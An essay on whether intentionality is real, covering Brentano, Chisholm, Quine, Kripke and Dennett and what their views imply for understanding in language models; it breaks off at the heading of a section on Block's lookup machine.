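# Whether intentionality is real or an illusion, and what follows for understanding in machines

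## What intentionality is, and the main answers to whether it is real

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining in Lisbon is about Lisbon and its weather. A hope that the rain there will stop is about the same things, but it is a different attitude to them. Perceptions, fears and memories are also intentional. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the idea by picturing the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intentionality has little to do with doing something on purpose. An intention to go shopping is one intentional state among many, and a belief that the shops are shut is another.

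Some things outside the mind seem to have the property too. A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon, and it can be wrong about where a street runs, but it is about the city only because somebody drew it as a map and other people use it as one. A thermostat is harder to classify. As the room cools, a metal strip inside it bends until, at, say, 19 degrees, it closes a circuit and starts the boiler. People say, usually as a joke, that the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief in a human head differs from the bent strip in kind or only in complexity. The same disagreement now extends to language models, the neural networks that engineers train to predict text and that can write fluently about Lisbon and other subjects.

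The content of a state is what it presents; the content of the belief about Lisbon is that it is raining there. A truth condition is the way the world must be for a belief or sentence to be true, in this case rain falling on Lisbon. A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief or a desire, that takes a stance on a content. Many attitudes can share one content: a person can believe that it is raining, want it to rain or fear that it will. Beliefs and desires differ partly in what should change when their content does not match the world: the belief should change to fit the world, whereas the world should change to fit the desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a shopper, whose shopping list works like a desire, and a detective following him, whose list of what he buys works like a belief. If the shopper's basket does not match the shopping list, the shopper should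 change the basket, but if the detective has written down the wrong items, the detective should correct the list.

### Brentano's thesis and how later readers took it

The modern discussion starts with the German philosopher Franz Brentano and his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted to establish psychology as a science with its own subject matter, so he needed a way to tell mental phenomena from physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* recounts six criteria he proposed. The one that made him famous is that a mental phenomenon always has an object. Whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever loves loves something. Brentano wrote that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it," so his thesis is that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed at an object.

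Critics have attacked both halves of Brentano's claim that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are directed at an object. Against the first half, a pain or a spell of low mood does not seem to be about anything, and Richard Rorty objected that pains and beliefs have nothing in common beyond our refusal to call them physical. Tănăsescu argues that even within Brentano's own psychology, sensations are not directed at an object. Michael Tye defends the first half by replying that a pain represents a part of the body. Against the second half, Place took up an argument by Martin and Pfeifer that the usual marks of intentionality fail to separate mental states from physical dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, so its fragility is also, in a sense, directed at an event that may never happen. Place concluded that several of the supposed marks of the mental, including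 Brentano's, are marks of dispositions in general.

Brentano called the feature "intentional inexistence", where "in-" means that the object exists in the mental act. Many readers have mistaken this for non-existence and taken Brentano to be asking how anyone can think about unicorns. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm read him this way, as saying that mental attitudes can have objects even when the objects do not exist. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that this cannot have been Brentano's point in 1874. Brentano held at the time that every science studies only appearances, such as colours, sounds and warmth, which are signs of an underlying reality that nobody can know as it is in itself. A sound that someone hears and a winged horse that someone imagines are both appearances that exist within the act, so the winged horse poses no special difficulty.

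The difficulty appears in remarks Brentano added in 1911, after he had come to believe that thoughts are about real things. He noted that one house can be larger than another only if both exist, but someone can think of a thing that doesn't exist. He therefore called thinking "quasi-relational," a term that Crane says does little more than name the problem. Crane also faults W. V. Quine and Hartry Field for crediting Brentano with the claim that nobody can explain aboutness in physical terms. That claim dates from the twentieth century, and Brentano was not worried about physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

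Brentano himself later rejected the literal reading of "in", protesting that he had never put the object inside the act. If the object were inside the act, he argued, a man who promises to marry would be promising to marry an object of thought, yet would keep his word by marrying a real person. Some recent scholars side with Brentano, citing other texts from the same period, but the wording of 1874 supports the literal reading: "Every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". Moran (2013), in *Intentionality*, points out that the passage also fails to distinguish "relation to a content" from "direction towards an object". Brentano's student Kasimir Twardowski drew that distinction in 1894, and it has lasted. When two people think of Lisbon, each thought has its own content, but the object of both is the city in Portugal, which, like most objects of thought, is not part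 of the thought itself.

### Why aboutness is hard to fit into physics

An ordinary relation, such as being next to something, requires the things it relates to exist. If a chair is next to a table, then there is a table. But a search can be about something that does not exist, as when Juan Ponce de León looked for the fountain of youth. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain aboutness by causes, since a fountain that does not exist can't have played any part in making his search about it.

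Philosophers have tried to tame such cases by logic. Alexius Meinong, another student of Brentano's, held that there are objects that do not exist, and that the fountain of youth is one of them. Bertrand Russell found this intolerable, as it lets in round squares, and in 1905 he offered a way to do without them. "Pegasus", he held, is short for a description such as "the winged horse", and a sentence of the form "the F is G" amounts to

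∃x[Fx & ∀y(Fy → y = x) & Gx]

or, in words, exactly one thing is F, and that thing is G. To deny that Pegasus exists is then to deny that there is exactly one winged horse, and the denial can be true without being about Pegasus at all. There is a price. "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" comes out false on the same treatment, because nothing fits the description that "Zeus" abbreviates, and yet the sentence looks plainly true. Nor does the analysis explain how a brain comes to have thoughts about horses and wings in the first place.

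A physical account of aboutness must also explain error. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox and takes it for a dog. Light from a fox caused Karl's belief, but the belief is false because it is that the animal is a dog. A chair's position next to a table, a planet's distance from the Sun and an electron's charge cannot be mistaken in this way. Physics describes what happens, and false beliefs happen just as true ones do. A physical account therefore has to find something in Karl or his history that makes his belief true only if the animal is a dog, even though a fox caused it.

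Finally, people think of a thing under one description and not under another. Chisholm gives an example in *Perceiving* (1957). In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man. By contrast, anyone who stood next to Eisenhower in 1944 stood next to Truman's successor, whatever anyone knew. In an example from McGinn's *The Objects of Intentionality*, a man at target practice shoots at what he takes to be a tree stump but is in fact his father. Asked what he is aiming at, he says a stump, but there is no stump, and a full description of the gun, the bullet and its path would mention only the father.

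To explain cases like Eisenhower's, Gottlob Frege proposed in 1892 that a name has both a reference, which is the thing it names, and a sense, which is the way it presents that thing. Someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, because the two names present the same planet, Venus, differently. This explains how the believer can be perfectly rational while not knowing that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. But Frege took a sense to be something abstract that a mind grasps, so anyone who wants a physical account must still explain what grasping a sense consists in.

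### Chisholm's tests

Chisholm tried to make these features precise by examining the sentences that report thoughts. On his account, a simple sentence is intentional if it meets any one of three conditions. First, it contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its negation implies that anything fitting that name or description exists, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" meets this condition, but "Diogenes sits in his tub" does not, because it implies that there is a tub. Second, it contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its negation implies that the clause is true, or that it is false, as in "James believes there are tigers in India". Third, replacing a name or description in the sentence with another that picks out the same thing can turn it from true to false, as with the sentence about Eisenhower.

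Chisholm used these tests to restate Brentano's thesis. In his version, we never need intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we have no use for elsewhere. People say that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12", for example, but we can say instead, without leaving anything out, that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register will yield a slip marked 12.

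Chisholm argued for the thesis by claiming that the same method fails with people. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might try to define his expectation as a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else. Or he might go to the right station believing it is the bus terminal, and be surprised to find her there. To fix the definition, we have to add what Jones perceives and where he believes he is, which are the kinds of notions the definition was supposed to replace. Chisholm did not present this as a proof. He allowed that the simple expectations of infants and animals might be defined this way, and that someone might one day define belief in terms of them.

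Philosophers have found several problems with these tests. Anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, whether or not she knew they were the same man, and she could not have seen him if he had not existed. A report of plain seeing therefore meets none of the conditions, although seeing seems as clear a case as any of a mental state with an object. Other sentences meet a condition without describing a mind. A compass carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even if they live at the North Pole, because no law of nature ties the needle to the bears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this logical feature of reports, which philosophers call intensionality (with an s), is neither necessary nor sufficient for aboutness in the thing reported. Sanford, in *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis*, found that some of Chisholm's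 definitions class a sentence as intentional but not its negation, and he proposed a repair. *Chisholm on Intentionality* maintains that no adequate version of the criteria has appeared.

The problem in the example of Jones and his aunt does not depend on how good the test for sentences is. It came from trying to say what expecting is without using any other mental term.

### Borrowed aboutness, and two senses of understanding

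Sentences are also an objection to Brentano, because a string of marks such as "There are tigers in India" is about tigers. The common reply is that the marks borrow their aboutness from the people who use them. Chisholm quotes John Hospers, who compares a sentence's meaning to the Moon's light, which we must look to the Sun to understand. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing, such as a road sign, a map or a sentence, has only because people use or interpret it that way. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has and that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. John Searle uses the distinction to argue that running a program is not understanding. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp version of it because, he argues, human aboutness is itself a product of natural selection.

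All sides can accept that a language model's output has derived intentionality, since people read it as being about things. They dispute whether the model has any intentionality beyond that, and whether it understands what it writes. "Understand" has two senses here. The first is grasping what words mean. To understand the sentence "the Moon raises the tides", a person must know what the Moon and the tides are and what would make the sentence true. The second is grasping how the facts about a subject are connected. For the tides, this includes knowing why most coasts have two high tides a day, why the largest come near new and full moon, and what would happen if the Moon were farther away.

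A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the other. Many people understand the sentence but could answer none of the questions, while a Breton fisherman who knows no English might answer most of them without being able to understand the sentence. He still has his own words and thoughts about the sea, so his case does not settle whether something could grasp how the tides work if none of its words or states were about tides. If a program correctly forecasts the tides for an altered lunar orbit, that is some evidence that it understands in the sense of grasping a subject. Whether its symbols mean tides, apart from what they mean to the people reading the forecast, depends on what one takes aboutness to be.

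### The main answers

Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can define the vocabulary of belief and desire in other terms. He concluded that either this vocabulary describes something real and physicalism is false, or physicalism is true and the vocabulary describes nothing. Few philosophers have been happy with either option. Many have tried to show that aboutness is physical, and others have looked for a middle position on whether the vocabulary describes anything real. Philosophers who accept that it describes nothing hold one of two views. Attitude eliminativism is the claim that there are no beliefs, desires or other propositional attitudes, though brains might still represent the world in some other way. Content eliminativism is the stronger claim that nothing, mental or linguistic, is about anything.

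| Is aboutness real? | What defenders of the answer hold | What decides whether a machine has it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and explicable in physical terms | A state is about something because of a physical or historical relation to it, such as carrying information about it or having a biological function that involves it | Whether the machine's internal states stand in that relation to things |
| Yes, and dependent on consciousness or biology | Aboutness comes from conscious experience, or from what living brains can do | Whether the machine is conscious, or has the same causal powers as a brain |
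| It depends on interpretation | A system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs predicts its behaviour well | How well that treatment works on the machine |
| No, it is an illusion | There are no beliefs and desires or, more strongly, nothing is about anything | On the stronger claim, nothing: machines lack aboutness and so do people |

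## Quine and Kripke on whether any fact settles meaning, 1960–1982

A physical account of aboutness needs some fact that makes a word or thought about one thing rather than another. W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke each presented an argument that no such fact exists. Quine looked for one in how people speak and what they would say. In Kripke's argument, any fact about a person is a candidate, including facts about what goes on in her mind.

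### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist trying to translate, without an interpreter, a language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, he asks "Gavagai?" on many occasions and notes whether the speaker agrees.

The linguist must first find out which answer means yes. If people answer either "Evet" or "Yok", he can repeat a speaker's remarks back to him, and the answer he usually gets is probably "yes". He can then check whether people agree to "Gavagai?" in the situations in which he would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine defines a sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to accept it, together with those that would prompt him to reject it. Quine treats the stimulations as patterns of light reaching the eye, not as rabbits,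 because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. So far the linguist is doing ordinary science, since the two sentences either have roughly the same stimulus meaning or don't, and he may guess wrong.

The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to parts of a rabbit that are still attached. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so speakers would say yes or no to "gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these it applied to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one.

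The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one he pointed to a minute ago, but first he has to know how to say "the same". Suppose he tries a likely phrase while pointing twice at one rabbit, and the speaker says yes. That answer fits two translations. If the phrase means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits, since a brief stage would have ended before he pointed again. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", gavagais are rabbit stages.

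Quine thinks this happens throughout a language. The linguist can translate sentences about what is in plain view. He can also find the words for "not", "and" and "or" by watching how they change people's answers. A word for "not", for example, turns a short sentence that people accept into one they reject. For nearly everything else he has to guess which foreign words match which English ones, and he can adjust one guess to make up for another. Two linguists could therefore write manuals that both fit everything the speakers say or would say, yet translate the same sentence in incompatible ways, sometimes with one translation true and the other false. Quine holds that there is then not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about", a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation.

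Noam Chomsky objected that every theory, including those in physics, goes beyond its evidence. Quine replied that translation would remain open even if we knew all the physical facts. He also argued that being bilingual doesn't settle which translation is right. He granted that a bilingual person has her own translation manual, somehow stored in her nerves. But a second bilingual could say all the same things in each language and still translate between them by a conflicting manual.

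Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals because, he admitted, that would mean translating an entire language a second time from scratch. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that longer expressions narrow the choice of translation. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", speakers who see a brown rabbit with one white foot should accept the phrase for "white gavagai", because a white rabbit part is in view. If they accept it only when the whole animal is white, that is evidence that they mean rabbits. A defender of Quine can retranslate the word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but that translation then has to work for snow and shirts too. Nobody has shown that such repairs always work across a whole language, so the rival manuals are a conjecture, though Quine wrote that there could be "no doubt" about them.

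John Searle objected in 1987 that he knows whether he means rabbits or rabbit stages. He concluded that if no behaviour shows the difference, there is more to meaning than behaviour.

### Why Quine thought talk of belief has no basis

A speaker's beliefs cannot settle what his word means. Suppose we say that it means "rabbit" if he is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. To say that he believes they are rabbits, and not rabbit stages, we must already have chosen a translation manual. Quine concluded that whatever is unsettled about meaning is unsettled about belief too. This gave him his own reason to agree with Chisholm on what both called Brentano's thesis, that intentional terms cannot be defined in non-intentional terms.

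Quine thought this result might show that intentional terms are indispensable and that the study of intention is a science in its own right, or it might show "the baselessness of intentional idioms and the emptiness of a science of intention". He took the second view. He argued that taking talk of belief at face value means supposing that one translation is correct even though nothing anyone says or would say makes it so. He saw little gain for science in supposing this merely because everyday talk of meaning and belief takes it for granted.

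Quine accepted everyday talk about beliefs. He thought that when we report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what we would say in it. We do the same for a mouse. Such reports can be more or less faithful, and daily life depends on them. But he allowed only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms when "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains, he denied a term such as "meaning" a place in an objective account of the world, but did not call it meaningless.

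Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, traces content eliminativism back to Quine, with good reason. Quine did allow that sentences such as "Gavagai" have a factual stimulus meaning, but that meaning is a set of stimulations and does not settle whether the speaker is talking about rabbits or rabbit stages.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke moved the problem from a foreign language to one's own. He presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him, and did not claim it as his own view.

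Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that, given what you have always meant by "+", the answer should be 5. You weren't using the sign for addition, he says, but for another function, quaddition or "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives as

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x, y < 57; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5

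The sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect. He asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. He will accept any kind of fact, provided it also shows why you ought to answer 125.

Your past sums don't settle which function you meant, because every one fits both. You might reply that you learned a general method for adding two numbers, which is to put together two heaps of marbles of those sizes and count the result. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule you cite to explain another rule is open to the same question.

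Kripke considers whether the fact that settles what you meant is your disposition to answer 125, which you had even before anyone asked. He has several objections. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she is correctly computing some other function. His most important objection is that a disposition is a fact about what you would say, while the sceptic asked what you ought to say.

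An inner feeling doesn't settle the matter either. Even if a special sensation, as distinctive as a headache, came with every use of "+", it would not determine that you should answer 125 and not 5. A mental picture of two heaps being pushed together would not help, because you could apply it in more than one way.

Finally, Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is a simpler function than quaddition. In his view, simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact that one of them gets right, and the sceptic doubts that there is. If the sceptic is right, there is, in Kripke's words, "no such thing as meaning anything by any word".

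### The adding machine

Kripke argues that the problem extends to machines, because even if a calculator's parts fix what it does, its physical behaviour does not settle which function it computes. Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but any real machine can take only finitely many of them before it runs out of room or wears out. Suppose an eight-digit calculator shows an error when you ask it to add 1 to 99,999,999. It may be an adding machine that has reached its limit, or a machine that correctly computes a function whose value at that point is "error".

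Machines also break. If a wire melts and a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57, we call this a malfunction because we think the machine is for adding. But an engineer who wanted quaddition might have chosen a wire that would melt at just that point, and for her the machine would be working correctly. As Feser (2012) argues in *Kripke contra computationalism*, we cannot find out which program a machine is running by setting aside its malfunctions, because what counts as a malfunction depends on the program.

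We normally decide whether a calculator is adding by asking what its designer intended, which gives the calculator derived intentionality, like a map's. This would be a reason to rank people above machines if there were a fact about what the designer meant by "add", but Kripke's sceptic also denies that there is one. If his whole argument works, it applies to the designer as well as the calculator. Someone who accepts only the part about machines still has to say what fact about people settles what they mean.

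The machine argument matters because many philosophers have held that mental states are functional states, which an organism has in the way that a computer runs a program. Kripke used the argument in a talk to criticize this view, called functionalism. Burgess (2016) notes that he did not define functionalism precisely there. One reply, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, is that the usual definition of physical computation already avoids the problem without circularity. To make such a reply work, one could list the conditions under which the calculator counts as working, such as a range of temperatures and voltages, without mentioning addition. A sceptic will ask why that list is the right one, since the other engineer's list would include the melted wire.

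Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a speaker alone makes it true that she means plus by "+". He holds that our agreement as a community still entitles us to say she means plus, if her answers match ours often enough. A calculator's answers match ours too, so defenders of this view would have to say whether it can belong to the community and, if not, why. Wright (1984) doubts that appealing to the community makes meaning objective, and thinks a community does no better on this point than a single speaker. Everyone might answer 125 to 68 + 57 without any fact showing that they ought to.

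### Replies to Kripke

The most popular reply is that you mean plus because of idealised dispositions: you would give the sum if you had unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke answers that nobody knows what you would say if your brain had enough extra matter to hold numbers of any size, and that you might go mad. If we stipulate that you would carry out what you intended by "+", we assume the meaning we were trying to explain. Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that science often uses idealisations of this kind. Nobody knows everything that would happen if gas molecules had no size, but we still learn something true about gases from the ideal gas law.

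Someone who adds column by column needs to know only the sums of single digits, and how to carry and move on to the next column. A finite set of dispositions then yields an answer for numbers of any length, and we can understand what it would be to run out of paper halfway. I think this is a good answer to the point about very long numbers. It is less helpful for explaining mistakes, because we still need to say, without mentioning addition, why forgetting to carry is a slip and not part of the procedure. Some philosophers try to explain this by what a mechanism was selected to do.

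Some philosophers also dispute Kripke's demand for an "ought". Paul Boghossian pointed out that if "green" means green, it follows that the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. Anandi Hattiangadi and others reply that "correctly" need only mean "truly". A liar uses "green" with its usual meaning and says something false, and whether he ought to have told the truth is a question for ethics. If they are right, a theory of meaning has to explain what makes 125 the true answer, but not why anyone ought to give it.

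In 1983 David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities in the world. Being an electron is a natural property in this sense, unlike belonging to an arbitrary list of objects. On his view, when a speaker's use fits two meanings equally well, she means the more natural one, so she means plus rather than quus, and rabbits rather than rabbit stages. Kripke's remark about simplicity doesn't refute this, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what meaning plus consists in, not as evidence of what she meant. Quine had already noticed that linguists prefer to translate a short word as "rabbit" and a long one as "rabbit part". He thought this preference was a useful habit and not a law about speech, whereas Lewis in effect turns a preference of this kind into a fact about meaning.

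This reply requires us to accept a ranking of properties that holds whatever anyone thinks, and that covers functions on numbers as well as properties like being an electron. Naturalness also can't settle meaning alone, since you could decide tomorrow to use a sign to mean quus and succeed. But if the reply works, it also applies to machines, and the calculator could compute addition even if nobody had designed it.

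Others, including Boghossian in 1989, have questioned why meaning plus by "+" must consist in some other fact. Perhaps it is a basic fact about you, which we can't explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or anything else. Kripke called this move desperate and found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. But that doesn't make the view contradictory, and Boghossian also argued that the alternative, that nothing means anything, is incoherent. Treating meaning as basic amounts to the first of Quine's two ways of taking Brentano's thesis. It also leaves us with no obvious way to tell which systems have the basic fact.

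None of these replies has won general agreement, and they lead to different questions about a language model. If a model adds correctly up to twelve digits and makes more and more errors beyond that, its record fits both addition with slips and some odd function computed without any. Someone who explains meaning by dispositions will want to examine how the model produces its answers. If it works through the columns and loses its place in long numbers, it is in much the same position as a tired person. If it has only a set of separate tricks for short numbers, there may be no single function that it is computing imperfectly. On Lewis's view, the model could mean plus in either case, so long as addition is the most natural function that fits well enough. If meaning is a basic fact, we may learn from the model's internals how it gets its answers without learning whether it means anything by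 them.

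## Dennett's view that content depends on interpretation, 1971–1991

Quine accepted everyday talk about beliefs but gave it no place in an objective account of the world. Daniel Dennett agreed with most of what Quine said about translation, but from 1971 on he argued that people really do have beliefs. In his view, to have beliefs is to behave in ways an observer could predict by attributing beliefs to you. If he is right, there is no further fact inside the speaker's head for Quine's linguist to find, and some machines have beliefs too.

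### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and you leave a rook where the computer can capture it without losing anything. Dennett describes three ways of predicting what it will do. One is to take the physical stance, which means finding out the state of every circuit and using the laws of physics to calculate what will happen next. This would work even if a chip was overheating, but it would take far too much calculation to be practical, and nobody predicts chess moves this way.

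From the design stance, you ignore the circuits and assume that the computer will do what its programmers designed it to do. If you had the program, you could follow its instructions by hand, listing the legal moves, looking several moves ahead and scoring each position. As long as nothing in the machine broke, you would predict its exact move, even if that move was a blunder. This would still take a lot of work, since a program may score millions of positions before it moves.

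From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules, can see the board and wants to win. Such an agent would take the rook, so you predict that the computer will. This takes a few seconds, and you needn't know anything about the program. But the prediction can go wrong in more ways, because the program may have a bug, or its makers may have set it to lose to beginners. Often several moves are good. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, guesses that perhaps half a dozen legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the intentional stance narrows the choice without always settling it.

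To use this stance on a person, you start with the beliefs she ought to have, which are mostly truths that matter to her and that she has been in a position to learn. You then add the desires she ought to have, starting with obvious ones such as food and comfort. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually includes many true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. You also start by assuming that people are perfectly rational, and lower your expectations as needed.

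### What makes something a believer

Dennett uses this strategy to define believers as well as to detect them. He claims that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" using the strategy. On his view, for a system to believe that it is raining is for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

This view seems to count far too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we often have no other practical way of getting.

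Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do, particle by particle, without treating anyone as a believer. It might then seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures who can't make such predictions. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. If a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they can predict each movement of his fingers. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who don't see what these movements have in common have overlooked a fact about the market.

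Some believers have far richer beliefs than others. Dennett jokingly grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then takes most of them back. Connected to different equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states about heat in particular. Dennett then imagines engineers giving it a camera that can recognise shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the machinery could do, until it is hard to imagine it working anywhere except in a heating system. At that point Dennett is happy to say that it has beliefs about heat. Strictly, some other interpretation always remains possible, and there was "no magic moment" at which the device became a believer.

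### Real patterns

Many readers have taken this to mean that beliefs are a useful fiction, and Dennett gave them some reason to. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, "strictly speaking", there are no beliefs, though we can't manage without talking about them. Mental fictionalism, a later position, accepts something like that reading. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to explain why he was still a mild realist.

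Dennett begins with a picture of alternating black and white bars, made of 900 dots, and then adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, you can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any dot, so the list takes 90 bits and the rule perhaps a few dozen more. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". With enough errors, no description using the bars is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, so the bars are no longer a real pattern.

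The same test works on a chess program. Suppose it has 32 legal moves at each turn. Five bits will identify any one of them, so a record of forty moves takes 200 bits. But if the program is trying to win, and nearly always plays one of the four strongest moves, two bits are usually enough. Even allowing for a couple of odd moves, the record shrinks to about 100 bits. The recipient also needs a method for finding strong moves, but only once, however many games you send. There is no such saving for the lectern, because "it stayed where it was" is already as short as a record can be.

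Describing moves in terms of beliefs and desires, even as a convenient fiction, can shorten the record of them only if the moves really follow a pattern. Dennett illustrates this with someone who bets on what people will do by working out what they believe and want, and who can expect to win more often than chance. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but they get rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

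Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to argue that the chess pattern need not come from something extra inside the computer, such as a genuine wish to win. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. Yet an arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells could form a working computer that plays chess against itself. You could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move in your head. The chess pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, even though the grid contains only cells.

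The stockbroker example is a problem for this test. Knowing that he wants to buy 500 shares tells you almost nothing about how his fingers will move, so it is hardly a short description of the full physical facts. It shortens the record only if we have already decided to record orders and leave out finger movements. More broadly, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's account of high-level models as compressed versions of fine detail. Dennett could reply that once we have chosen what to record, it is not up to us whether the record can be shortened. That seems right, but it means the patterns we find depend partly on what we choose to look at.

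Quine's rival translation manuals agreed on everything speakers would say, but Dennett thinks interpretation can be indeterminate even when rival accounts predict different behaviour. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well over many years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he always allowed for, just as Brown did when he wrongly guessed whether she would order steak or lobster. If neither account does better overall, Dennett says, there may be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers.

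Jerry Fodor would look for the answer in Ella's brain, because he thought beliefs were sentence-like structures stored there. In 1981 Dennett also expected some version of that theory to prove correct. But he insisted that it was a guess about how brains work, and that people would still have beliefs if it were wrong.

### The vending machine and the robot

Many of Dennett's opponents, including Searle, don't dispute what he says about chess computers, because they think a machine's states are about things only in a derived sense, as a map is. Dennett replies that human thoughts are also about things only in a derived sense.

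Dennett starts with a device he calls a two-bitser, which accepts US quarters in a drinks machine. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and if a metal slug puts it into the same state, that is a mistake. Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter because US mints struck both from the same stock. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, then that is what it now detects, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. If the device reached Panama by accident, its state means nothing there until somebody puts it to use.

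Hardly anyone objects to this claim about a vending machine, but Dennett also makes it about people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, wakes up on a planet full of animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. He sees one and thinks "horse". Fodor, Searle and others hold that there is a fact about whether he now has a false belief about horses or a true belief about these other animals, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, just as there is none about the two-bitser on its first day in Panama.

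Dennett uses his second story to try to weaken the feeling that people must be different. In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you, so you build a robot to carry the capsule around. It has to find energy, avoid danger and decide when to cooperate with other robots. Over four centuries it will have to set itself goals that you never thought of, and another robot might even talk it out of protecting you.

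A critic who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's planning is about things only in a sense borrowed from you. But natural selection built us, and Richard Dawkins had argued in 1976 that our bodies are survival machines for our genes. We can plan because planning helped our ancestors' genes to survive, just as the robot can plan because planning keeps you alive. We now have aims that do our genes no good, but the robot can also acquire aims that do you no good. Dennett concludes that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, then ours is derived too.

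Unlike you when you built the robot, natural selection has no intentions. Dennett agrees that evolution represents nothing and has no foresight, so it is odd to say that we borrow our intentionality from it. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, calls intentionality derived only if it comes from some other intentionality, and original if it comes from natural facts that are not about anything. By her definition, content that natural selection produced would be original, even if it arose just as Dennett describes.

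This dispute is partly over the word "derived", but the more important question is whether selection settles exactly what our states are about. Dennett thinks it often doesn't, because when biologists can defend two accounts of what an organ is for, evolution left no record of a purpose that could decide between them. The robot story also works without the word "derived". Anyone who thinks we have genuine beliefs despite originating in natural selection needs some other reason to deny them to the robot. Fred Dretske thought the robot might acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when first switched on.

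### Block's lookup machine

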